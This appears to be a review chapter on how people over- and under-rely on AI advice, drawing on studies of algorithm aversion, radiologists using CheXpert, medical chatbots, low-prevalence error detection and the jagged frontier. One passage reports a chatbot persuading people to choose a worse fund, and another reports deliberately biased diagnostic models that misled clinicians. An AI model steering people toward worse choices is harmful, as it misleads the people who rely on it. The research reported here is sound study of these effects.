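AI advice can also make people less sure of themselves. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld reported this effect in a 2025 conference paper, *Algorithm Aversion*, and again in the journal *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Salvador (2026) describes the newer experiment in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. Each of 440 participants had a short conversation with another player, chose how much money to give that player and predicted how much the player had given in return. Participants then saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below their own.

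Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, and confidence fell most among those who rejected it. Every participant received advice, so some of the fall might have happened anyway when they rated their confidence a second time.

These results are compatible with the chatbot experiments if people treat the AI as a fairly reliable second opinion. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a person believes the AI is right 70% of the time. If the person is 80% sure of one answer and the AI gives the other, the person should keep their answer but be only 63% sure of it. Someone who was 60% sure should switch, and would then be 61% sure of the new answer. Someone with no idea should go from 50% to 70% sure of the AI's answer. Conflicting advice therefore lowers confidence most among people who reject it, as Soleimanof and Neufeld found, while advice raises the confidence of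 people who had no answer.

The film questions were hard, so many participants probably had no firm answer for the AI to contradict. In the puzzle experiments, the chatbot's wrong answer was often the one people already had in mind, so it would have confirmed their mistake. Participants in both sets of experiments also got an explanation or supporting detail with the answer, while Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants saw only an estimate.

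Jones and colleagues tested how people responded when a chatbot argued against their answers. On the questions participants had been least sure of, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. On the questions they had been most sure of and had answered correctly, average confidence fell from 95% to 81%. The researchers had selected the lowest and highest confidence ratings, which would probably have moved towards the average on a second rating even without a chatbot. That could explain much of the fall in confidence but not all of the rise, because 76% is well above the average of about 64% that a similar group of students gave across all 30 questions.

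## Rejecting or losing correct advice

A team can score below the AI alone even if wrong advice never changes the person's mind. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the model scores 90 and the radiologist 84. Suppose the radiologist keeps the correct reading on all 6 scans where only the radiologist is right, but accepts the model's advice on just 4 of the 12 scans where only the model is right. Adding the 78 scans that both read correctly, the team scores 78 + 6 + 4 = 88, two below the model, because the radiologist rejected eight correct recommendations.

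A human-AI team does worse than the AI alone whenever it rejects more correct recommendations than there are items that only the person gets right. The number of such items usually falls as the AI improves.

A single rejection can also be disastrous. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgment.

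### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named one possible cause in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. Researchers now often use "algorithm aversion" more loosely, for any tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgment.

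Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise.

The two findings are compatible because choosing an adviser and using a piece of advice are different decisions. In three experiments with 1,176 people, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found that participants followed investment recommendations more often, and were more satisfied with them, when they came from ChatGPT rather than a financial professional. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Seeing interim investment results weakened the preference for ChatGPT's advice. That resembles what Dietvorst and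 colleagues found, although the paper attributes the weaker preference to results distracting people from the quality of the recommendation.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* treats how a preference for human advisers affects people's use of advice as an open question. A survey of attitudes cannot answer it, because someone who says they would rather have a human adviser may still follow an AI.

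People can be willing to follow an AI and still use it badly. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had significantly less influence. The participants showed no aversion to AI, though some aversion would have helped those who were given the misleading chatbot.

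Giving a person the final say over an AI's advice doesn't always mean that good advice is lost. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large European savings bank to produce investment advice in two ways, one with AI alone and one in which a banker had the final say over the AI's output. The bankers' involvement did not lower the quality of the advice. It also benefited customers, which Yang, Bauer and colleagues attribute largely to the emotional appeal of having a human involved. Where customers are reluctant to act on an AI's advice, a human who adds nothing to its accuracy may still make them more likely to use it.

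### Too little weight on a better adviser

People also discount advice from other people, so not every rejection of an AI's advice is algorithm aversion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 37% of the way towards advice when the description of the adviser was neutral, 32% when it suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality.

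Moving even 48% of the way to the AI's estimate can be far too little. Suppose a person's expected squared error is four times the AI's and their errors are unrelated. The person then minimizes the team's expected squared error by moving 80% of the way. If they move only 48%, the team's expected squared error is 31% higher than the AI's own. With a 48% move, the team does worse than the AI alone whenever the person's expected squared error is more than about 2.8 times the AI's.

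People may reject correct advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this explanation alongside anchoring on one's first estimate, and notes that both may operate at once. For example, a radiologist who sees only "70%" from a model knows which details led to their own reading, but not what led to the model's.

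Another possibility is that people don't realise the adviser is better. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested this in two experiments with 89 people. Participants watched dots move on a screen for half a second, estimated the direction and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one.

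Each participant worked with seven advisers, for 54 rounds each. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two were as accurate as the participant, but one was generally more confident and the other less confident. Two more differed in how well their confidence indicated when they were right, and the last matched the participant on all these traits.

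In the first experiment, the more accurate adviser raised participants' accuracy by 16 points, but they were still 6 points less accurate than the adviser. An ideal decision-maker with the same information would have scored 12 points higher than the participants. With advisers about as accurate as themselves, participants did better than either they or the adviser did alone. The less accurate adviser neither helped nor harmed them.

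The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern across many studies, but here the people and the task stayed the same and only the adviser changed. The difference can therefore be explained by people favouring their own answers, but not by better judgment about when to trust themselves. On average, participants moved 36% of the way towards the advice. About 50% would have been right, because the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. Participants moved less than halfway even towards the more accurate adviser.

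Zonca and colleagues also found that participants gave extra weight to advisers who were generally confident, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. But when an adviser was unusually confident in a particular answer, participants made far too little use of that information. They came much closer to making full use of changes in their own confidence.

In the second experiment, participants were told before each set of rounds how accurate they and the adviser were, and how well each party's confidence indicated when it was right. They still finished 4 points below the more accurate adviser and 10 points below the ideal, so not knowing the adviser's ability was not the main problem. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), the University of Milano-Bicocca's press release for the study, attributes this to people deciding a little too often that the current case is an exception,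 even though they accept that an adviser generally knows more than they do.

The experiments had no human advisers for comparison, so they cannot show that people discount artificial advice more than human advice. Participants also couldn't check the advice by looking at the dots again or asking the adviser for its reasons, as a doctor or lawyer often could.

### Making both mistakes at once

The same person can both over-rely and under-rely on an AI. Suppose the two disagree on 30 items, with the AI right on 20 and the person right on 10. If the person cannot tell which answers are right, accepting more of the advice means rejecting fewer of the AI's 20 correct answers but also accepting more of its 10 wrong ones.

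| How the person responds to the 30 disagreements | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of the advice at random | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Accepts 50% at random | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Accepts 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice | 4 | 2 | 6 |

In the second row, the person rejects half of the right advice and accepts half of the wrong advice. Urging that person to trust the AI more would reduce their total mistakes, because the AI is right more often than wrong, but they would also accept more wrong advice. Only the person in the last row, who can partly tell good advice from bad, makes few mistakes of both kinds. The participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment resembled the people in the first three rows, because they accepted right and wrong advice at almost the same rate.

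Experienced people with something at stake also reject correct advice and follow wrong advice. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates that had built up a record over several rounds. On questions where players saw the AI's suggestions before answering, they failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%. The teams still did better than either the people or the AI alone.

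Each team had two AI teammates. Teams were worst at taking correct advice when one AI gave it and the other agreed with the team's wrong answer. In those cases, they failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Players trusted the wrong suggestion and rejected the right one in the same decision, because only the wrong suggestion matched their own answer.

On other questions, the AI could answer for the team without anyone seeing its answer first, unless the players had muted it. Of the decisions to mute, 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost the benefit of the AI's right answers.

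### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared both kinds of mistake in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public. The members of the public came from nine countries, were aged 25 or under, and had attended university.

Participants classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy, using three features such as the shape of the tail. They then saw a recommendation, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The main comparison includes only trials with AI advice and easier pictures, where participants could check every feature.

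| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, on trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy in practice rounds, without advice | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. On trials with wrong advice, the rates were about twice as high, after adjustment for practice accuracy, knowledge of AI and other differences. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often.

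Kahn and colleagues count every trial in the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice, but the data don't support this. The cadets saw about 1,180 easier pictures. About 44% of trials came with AI advice, so roughly 520 of those pictures would have had it. The 516 trials must therefore include nearly all of those with AI advice, whether or not the cadet disagreed with it. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

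In most of the 229 cases, the cadets were probably already right without the advice, since they identified 77% of the practice aircraft without help. The advice was right in about half of the trials, so counting all 229 cases as rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice more than four times in five. To measure rejection, the researchers would need to count only the trials in which a participant was wrong at first and the AI was right.

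The difference in following wrong advice is more reliable, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets had more training in AI and military decisions and were much better at the task. The other group scored close to chance in practice, which leaves people little reason to prefer their own answer. The researchers surveyed that group in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had also been exposed to chatbots for longer.

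The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the recommendation came from a source described as extensively tested as when it came from one still in testing, while the comparison group switched at almost the same rate for both. Neither group switched significantly more or less often for an AI than for a human analyst, which is further evidence against the idea that people keep their own answers because they dislike algorithms.

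### Radiologists who underweight the AI and count evidence twice

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI, helps explain how one expert can make both mistakes. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model published in 2019, which gives a probability for each condition based only on the X-ray, without the patient's clinical history.

The researchers compared accuracy using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with a condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's own scored 0.88, so each had information the other lacked.

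Even so, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, whereas the clinical history did. The radiologists did take the AI into account, as their estimates moved towards its predictions. Before starting, they had read about its accuracy and seen its output on 50 example patients, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

On average, the gains and losses from the AI's predictions cancelled out. Predictions helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. A radiologist who combined the information correctly would not do worse on average in any of these situations, because they could always ignore the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for errors in how radiologists combined the predictions with their own information, and the model that best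 fitted their data included two such errors.

Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own evidence. On its own, this error wastes good advice but cannot make a radiologist perform worse than they would without the AI. Any prediction that changes their answer at reduced weight would also have changed it at full weight, so they switch only when an ideal decision-maker would, but not often enough.

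Second, they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues' model, described earlier, contains the same mistake. This mistake can make a reader perform worse, even one who gives the AI's prediction too little weight.

A hypothetical radiologist gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, which in the odds form of Bayes' rule means taking its square root. On one X-ray, the radiologist notices a shadow but knows the patient has no cough, and favours "normal" by 1.5 to 1. Taken alone, the AI's prediction favours disease by 4 to 1. The radiologist counts it as 2 to 1 and switches to "disease". But the AI's prediction reflects the same shadow the radiologist had already considered, so it adds only 1.2 to 1 in favour of disease. The correct odds still favour "normal", by 1.25 to 1.

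On another X-ray, the same radiologist favours "normal" by 3 to 1, and the AI again favours disease by 4 to 1, this time because of a detail the radiologist missed. The radiologist again counts the AI's advice as only 2 to 1 for disease and keeps "normal", although the correct combined odds favour disease by 1.33 to 1. Counting the advice as 2 to 1 both times led the radiologist to follow the AI when it added little and reject it when it added a lot.

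Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the AI. Training that gives radiologists accurate information about the AI would help only with mistaken beliefs. In Zonca and colleagues' simpler task, explicit information about the adviser did not remove the loss.

### Who should decide

If radiologists gain nothing on average from seeing the AI's predictions, a hospital might do better to divide the cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign them, weighing the quality of diagnosis against the cost of the radiologist's time, which averaged 2.8 minutes per patient. Depending on the AI's prediction, software would send each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist who does not see the prediction, or to a radiologist who does.

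For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or the radiologist alone. Showing the radiologist the AI's prediction was rarely best, because it took radiologist time without reliably improving quality. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, a radiologist with AI would have been the best choice for many more patients.

This finding is evidence against always showing AI predictions to experts, but it depends on how these radiologists used one particular tool, CheXpert, which gave them probabilities without reasons. By contrast, the law students who reviewed default judgments could open the passages behind each recommendation, and they did slightly better than the AI on most requirements.

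The calculation also measures quality by agreement with a panel of five experienced radiologists. If the panel missed a condition on the X-ray, an AI that also missed it would get full credit. And when a case goes to the AI alone, nobody is there to catch a rare but serious error. The referee raised this concern about average scores in the 2024 meta-analysis.

### Answers that get lost in conversation

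In all of these experiments, people saw the AI's answer and then decided whether to use it. In a conversation, the right answer may never appear because the user left out relevant information, or it may appear among several others and go unnoticed. The team then does worse than the AI alone, even though the user never knowingly rejected a correct answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 members of the public in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave participants written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what kind of care to seek. Participants used either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked, such as a search engine. The models date from spring 2024.

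When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than people who used other sources.

Users often did not give the model details it needed. The model mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer.

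Small losses at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose 60 out of 100 users describe their symptoms fully and 40 leave something out, and the model names the right condition for 57 of the first group and 20 of the second. If users then choose the right condition 60% of the time when the model suggests it, only about 46 of the 100 end up with the right answer. If all 100 had described their symptoms fully, the model would have named the right condition for 95.

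A patient would therefore not get the 94.9% by leaving the decision to the model, because someone still has to notice the symptoms, judge which ones matter and describe them. In the radiology experiment, using the AI alone was a realistic alternative because it needed only the X-ray. Here it would be realistic only if the model could find out the relevant symptoms by questioning the patient.

Doctors can also gain little from a model that outscores them, even though they should be good at describing a case. In a trial in November and December 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the rest had only their usual resources.

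The doctors' median score per case was 76% with the model and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but the interval was wide (2 to 30 points) because there were only a few cases. The doctors with the model were also not significantly faster.

The scores don't reveal how the model's advantage was lost. Some doctors may have asked it narrow questions, as if it were a search engine, and never received its assessment of the whole case. Others may have read its diagnosis and preferred their own. These two problems would need different remedies. Goh and colleagues conclude that both the technology and the workforce need development before doctors can benefit.

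Later results suggest that how doctors receive the model's answer matters a great deal. In Everett and colleagues' "tool to teammate" trial, doctors who received the AI's own diagnoses of each case scored nearly as high as the AI alone. The doctors and the AI system were different from those in the earlier trial, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that doctors don't always lose the advantage of a better model.

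Conversation does not always lose information either. In the data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people who talked to GPT-4o, one of the models that Bean and colleagues used, did better than people alone or the model alone. But they were answering multiple-choice questions, which already contained everything the model needed, whereas a patient has to work out what to tell it.

More medical knowledge could have recovered little of what users lost in the trial by Bean and colleagues, because the models already named a relevant condition nearly every time they had the full scenario. The models in both medical trials are now several generations old, and later models know more medicine, but to recover those losses a newer model would have to get the missing details from the user and make its main conclusion hard to overlook.

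## Which AI errors people catch and which they miss

The same person can catch one AI error and miss the next. A radiologist would dismiss a box the AI drew around a pacemaker, but might accept one around a patch of dense tissue that looks a little like a tumour. Whether people catch an error depends partly on how hard the case is, how plausible the wrong answer looks, how often the AI makes mistakes, and whether those mistakes occur where people expect them.

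### Errors on easy and hard tasks

People catch an AI's error most easily when they already know the answer. They tend to miss more errors on hard cases, where they know less and rely on the AI more. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) describes experiments in which participants sorted shapes with an automated aid. Participants were more likely to seek help on difficult tasks, and the help influenced them more.

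An error on an easy task might damage an AI's reputation more than an error on a hard one, because a user may wonder what else it gets wrong. Language models that can write in dozens of languages have miscounted the letters in common words. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use an AI less after seeing it fail at an easy task than after seeing it fail at a hard one.

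In one experiment, 577 US adults saw an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on each of eight new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. The software set a random price, which participants paid only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, which is 30 cents for someone who expects the tool to succeed 60% of the time.

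| What participants saw | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10 | 27 cents |
| 3 failures in 10 | 24 cents |
| 5 failures in 10 | 21 cents |
| Failures on the simplest diagrams | 23 cents |
| Failures on the most complex diagrams | 25 cents |

More failures led to lower bids, but failures on easy diagrams did not lower them significantly more than failures on hard ones (*p* = 0.16). Difficulty mattered no more after several failures than after one. People's ratings of how useful they expected AI in general to be did fall slightly more after failures on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people judged an AI to be less accurate after it failed on easy tasks. Failures on easy tasks may therefore change people's opinion of an AI without changing how much they use it.

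Participants also responded weakly to the number of failures. If the tool failed as often on the new diagrams as on the old ones, a try was worth 45 cents to people who had seen one failure and 25 cents to people who had seen five, but the two groups' bids differed by only 5 or 6 cents. Participants wrote their own prompts, though, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool.

The average bid also doesn't show whether people learned where the tool fails. Someone who saw it fail on complex diagrams should bid high for simple ones and low for complex ones, and someone who saw it fail on simple ones should do the reverse, but both could have the same average. Participants received a summary of the failures, so the experiment measures how people react to errors they know about, not whether they would have noticed them.

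### Plausible errors that follow a pattern

Clinicians in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues had to notice the AI's errors themselves. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of each patient's acute respiratory failure. They assessed two patients without AI and six with AI predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high risk of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction.

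Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far the predictions moved them from that baseline.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without heatmaps, a biased prediction harmed clinicians' diagnoses about four times as much as a standard one helped them. According to The Hospitalist, most of the harm came from diagnosing conditions the patients did not have. The heatmaps for biased predictions highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but they did not significantly reduce the harm. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice.

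The bias was hard to see because each prediction looked reasonable. Pneumonia is a common diagnosis in an 80-year-old who cannot breathe properly, so no single case reveals the bias. If a model's mistakes are random, some will clearly contradict the symptoms or the scan, and a doctor is likely to catch those.

People can find a pattern in a model's errors only if they compare many cases and know which predictions were wrong. Suppose a tenth of a doctor's patients are over 80, and a model is right on 60% of them and 95% of everyone else, or 91.5% overall. Over 100 patients, the doctor would see four errors among the ten patients over 80 and four or five among the other 90. To discover the bias, the doctor would have to remember these errors and notice that nearly half involved patients over 80. The clinicians in the experiment saw only three biased predictions each.

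An AI's bias may also match the user's own. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of training data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model could learn from those records that women are at lower risk. A doctor who also underdiagnoses women would then take the model's error as confirmation.

The experiment had no group that saw equally many scattered errors, so it does not directly show that a consistent bias is harder to notice. It was also a web survey of fairly young clinicians, who may have taken less care than they would with real patients. Once somebody has found a consistent bias, though, it is easier to correct than scattered errors. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, a one-line warning about the type of item the AI got wrong was enough to help people, and nobody could write such a warning about scattered errors.

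### Rare errors

A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual searches for rare targets, such as weapons in suitcases. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

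Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, people remain about as able to tell them from other things. Mainly, they demand more evidence before they report a target. As a result, they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms.

This is partly sensible. In the standard model from signal detection theory, a person reports a target when the evidence for it passes a cut-off. If *r* is the share of images with a target and *d*′ is the measure of skill described earlier, the cut-off that leads to the fewest mistakes in total is

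cut-off = *d*′/2 + ln((1 − *r*)/*r*) / *d*′

The cut-off rises as targets become rarer. The last column shows the miss rates the model predicts for a person with a *d*′ of 3.

| Share with a target | Targets missed in the experiment | Targets missed by someone who minimises total mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% |

If the model fits, participants missed fewer rare targets than someone trying only to maximise accuracy would have. Their caution about reporting targets is still a problem because missing a weapon or tumour is much worse than raising a false alarm, and accuracy counts both errors equally.

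Someone who reviews an AI's outputs is also searching for a rare target, a wrong output. If people miss AI errors at the rates in the experiment, they would miss 16% of the errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 30% when it is wrong 1% of the time. They would still miss fewer errors in total with the more accurate AI, 0.3 per 100 outputs instead of 1.6. Halving an AI's error rate increases the number of missed errors only if people's miss rate more than doubles.

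Studies of automation also suggest that a more reliable aid can make people worse at catching its errors and still improve their overall performance. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a 2025 study, participants' overall performance rose and fell with the automation's reliability.

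The low-prevalence effect is also less general than the first experiments suggested. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues describe several recent studies, including one on road hazards and one on blood cells, in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Such feedback teaches people how rare the targets are. It therefore has both a benefit and a drawback for training people to check AI. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a bad chatbot only when they found out that it had been wrong, but the same feedback about a good chatbot would teach them that its errors are rare.

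Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote helps only if each reviewer catches more than half of the errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgments usually reduced misses. But in a task where a tenth of the items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them, adding judgments made the group worse. If three people each miss 40% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 35%, but if they each miss 60%, it misses 65%. If one objection were enough to flag an output, three people who each miss 60% would together miss only about 22%, but they would also raise more false alarms.

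### Less effort with a better AI

People may also put less effort into checking an AI they know is good. Dell'Acqua models this choice in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Suppose that checking a case always reveals the right answer, but takes effort that the person values at a fifth of a correct decision. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, checking is worth the effort, so the person checks every case and is always right. If the AI is wrong only 15% of the time, the person does better by following it without checking, and accuracy falls to 85%. Both choices are reasonable for the person, but an employer who cares only about accuracy would do better with the less accurate AI.

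Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applicants on their mathematical ability. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's skills, so there was a right answer for each. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had one they knew to be 75% accurate, 85% accurate or perfect. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often than those with the 75% AI and spent less time on each application. They were also less accurate, but the difference was significant only on a score that took their confidence into account.

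Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. On these figures, teams did no better with an AI that was ten percentage points more accurate. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, and notes that one group read that its AI had been performing "very well" and the other just "well". This wording may have affected recruiters more than the numbers did.

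Collins's estimates also suggest that inattention was not the main problem. Recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had paid no attention and followed every recommendation. They scored more than ten points lower, so they must have overridden correct recommendations on more than a tenth of applications. Because the study reports overall accuracy rather than how often recruiters accepted wrong advice, it is stronger evidence that people work less when an AI is better than that they catch fewer of its errors.

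### Errors in unexpected places

People could save effort and still catch errors if they knew where to look. This is difficult to know because an AI may do one task well and fail at another that seems equally hard to the user. Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularised the term "jagged frontier" for this problem in 2023. Their experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, so it is out of date as a test of what AI can do.

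About half of the consultants worked on up to 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe. The researchers had checked that these tasks were within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and received quality ratings over 30% higher than those without it. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that contained crucial details about how to read it. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion even with all of the material.

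| Group | Right recommendation | Coherence of the recommendation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and guidance on using it | 60.0% | 7.3 |

Most of the consultants with GPT-4 still gave the right recommendation. But compared with the group without AI, right answers were about one-sixth less common among consultants given only GPT-4, and more than a quarter less common among those also given guidance on writing prompts. The guidance did not protect people and may have made things worse, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was not significant at the usual level (*p* = 0.08). Both GPT-4 groups also finished sooner than the consultants without AI.

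Using GPT-4 also made consultants' wrong recommendations seem more coherent to graders who did not know the right answer. A manager who reads such a recommendation has less reason to question it than the consultant had. The result comes from a single task that the researchers picked because GPT-4 failed at it, so it shows what can happen when people use GPT-4 for tasks beyond its abilities, but not how often they do so.

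### What people expect an AI to get wrong

People's mental models of an AI, meaning their beliefs about where it succeeds and fails, tend to be too simple. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. The assumption is often fair for humans, since someone who can solve a differential equation can usually do long division.

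Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways that software could predict, but their expectations did not match where language models succeeded and failed. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. One likely reason is that impressive answers encourage people to trust a model with questions it cannot answer, while they give a weak model fewer such questions.

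*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes, from theory, that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot find out where it is reliable. Recent experimental evidence is more encouraging for people who get practice and feedback. In the trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, teams could stop an AI teammate from answering, and did so up to 30% more often on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Most of these decisions came late, but they still gained 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have.

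The same players were worse at judging individual answers. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were signs that an AI's answer was right, but players trusted answers more when they contained quotations or resembled the question on the surface. The AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models fail in different places, so what the players learned about these models may be of little use with newer ones.

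Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how such knowledge forms and becomes outdated in two papers from 2019. In *Beyond Accuracy*, they call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Their participants worked better with an AI whose errors followed a simple, consistent rule. They had many rounds to learn the rule and found out how each decision turned out, which may explain why consistent errors helped them when consistent bias harmed Jabbour's clinicians.

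*Updates in Human-AI Teams* found that an update can make an AI more accurate but the team less accurate. Suppose that in every 100 cases, an AI gets all 80 ordinary ones right and all 20 unusual ones wrong. Its user has learned to accept its advice on ordinary cases and ignore it on unusual ones, and gets 15 of the 20 right alone. The team gets 95 cases right. After an update, the AI gets 16 of the unusual cases right but only 74 of the ordinary ones, so its own accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If the user's habits stay the same, the team now gets 74 + 15 = 89 cases right.

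Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if the AI stays right wherever it was right before. They propose training that penalises new errors more heavily than old ones. If the update had raised the AI's accuracy to 90 only by fixing its errors on ten of the unusual cases, the team would still have scored 95 without the user having to learn anything.

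## Ways of helping people catch AI errors

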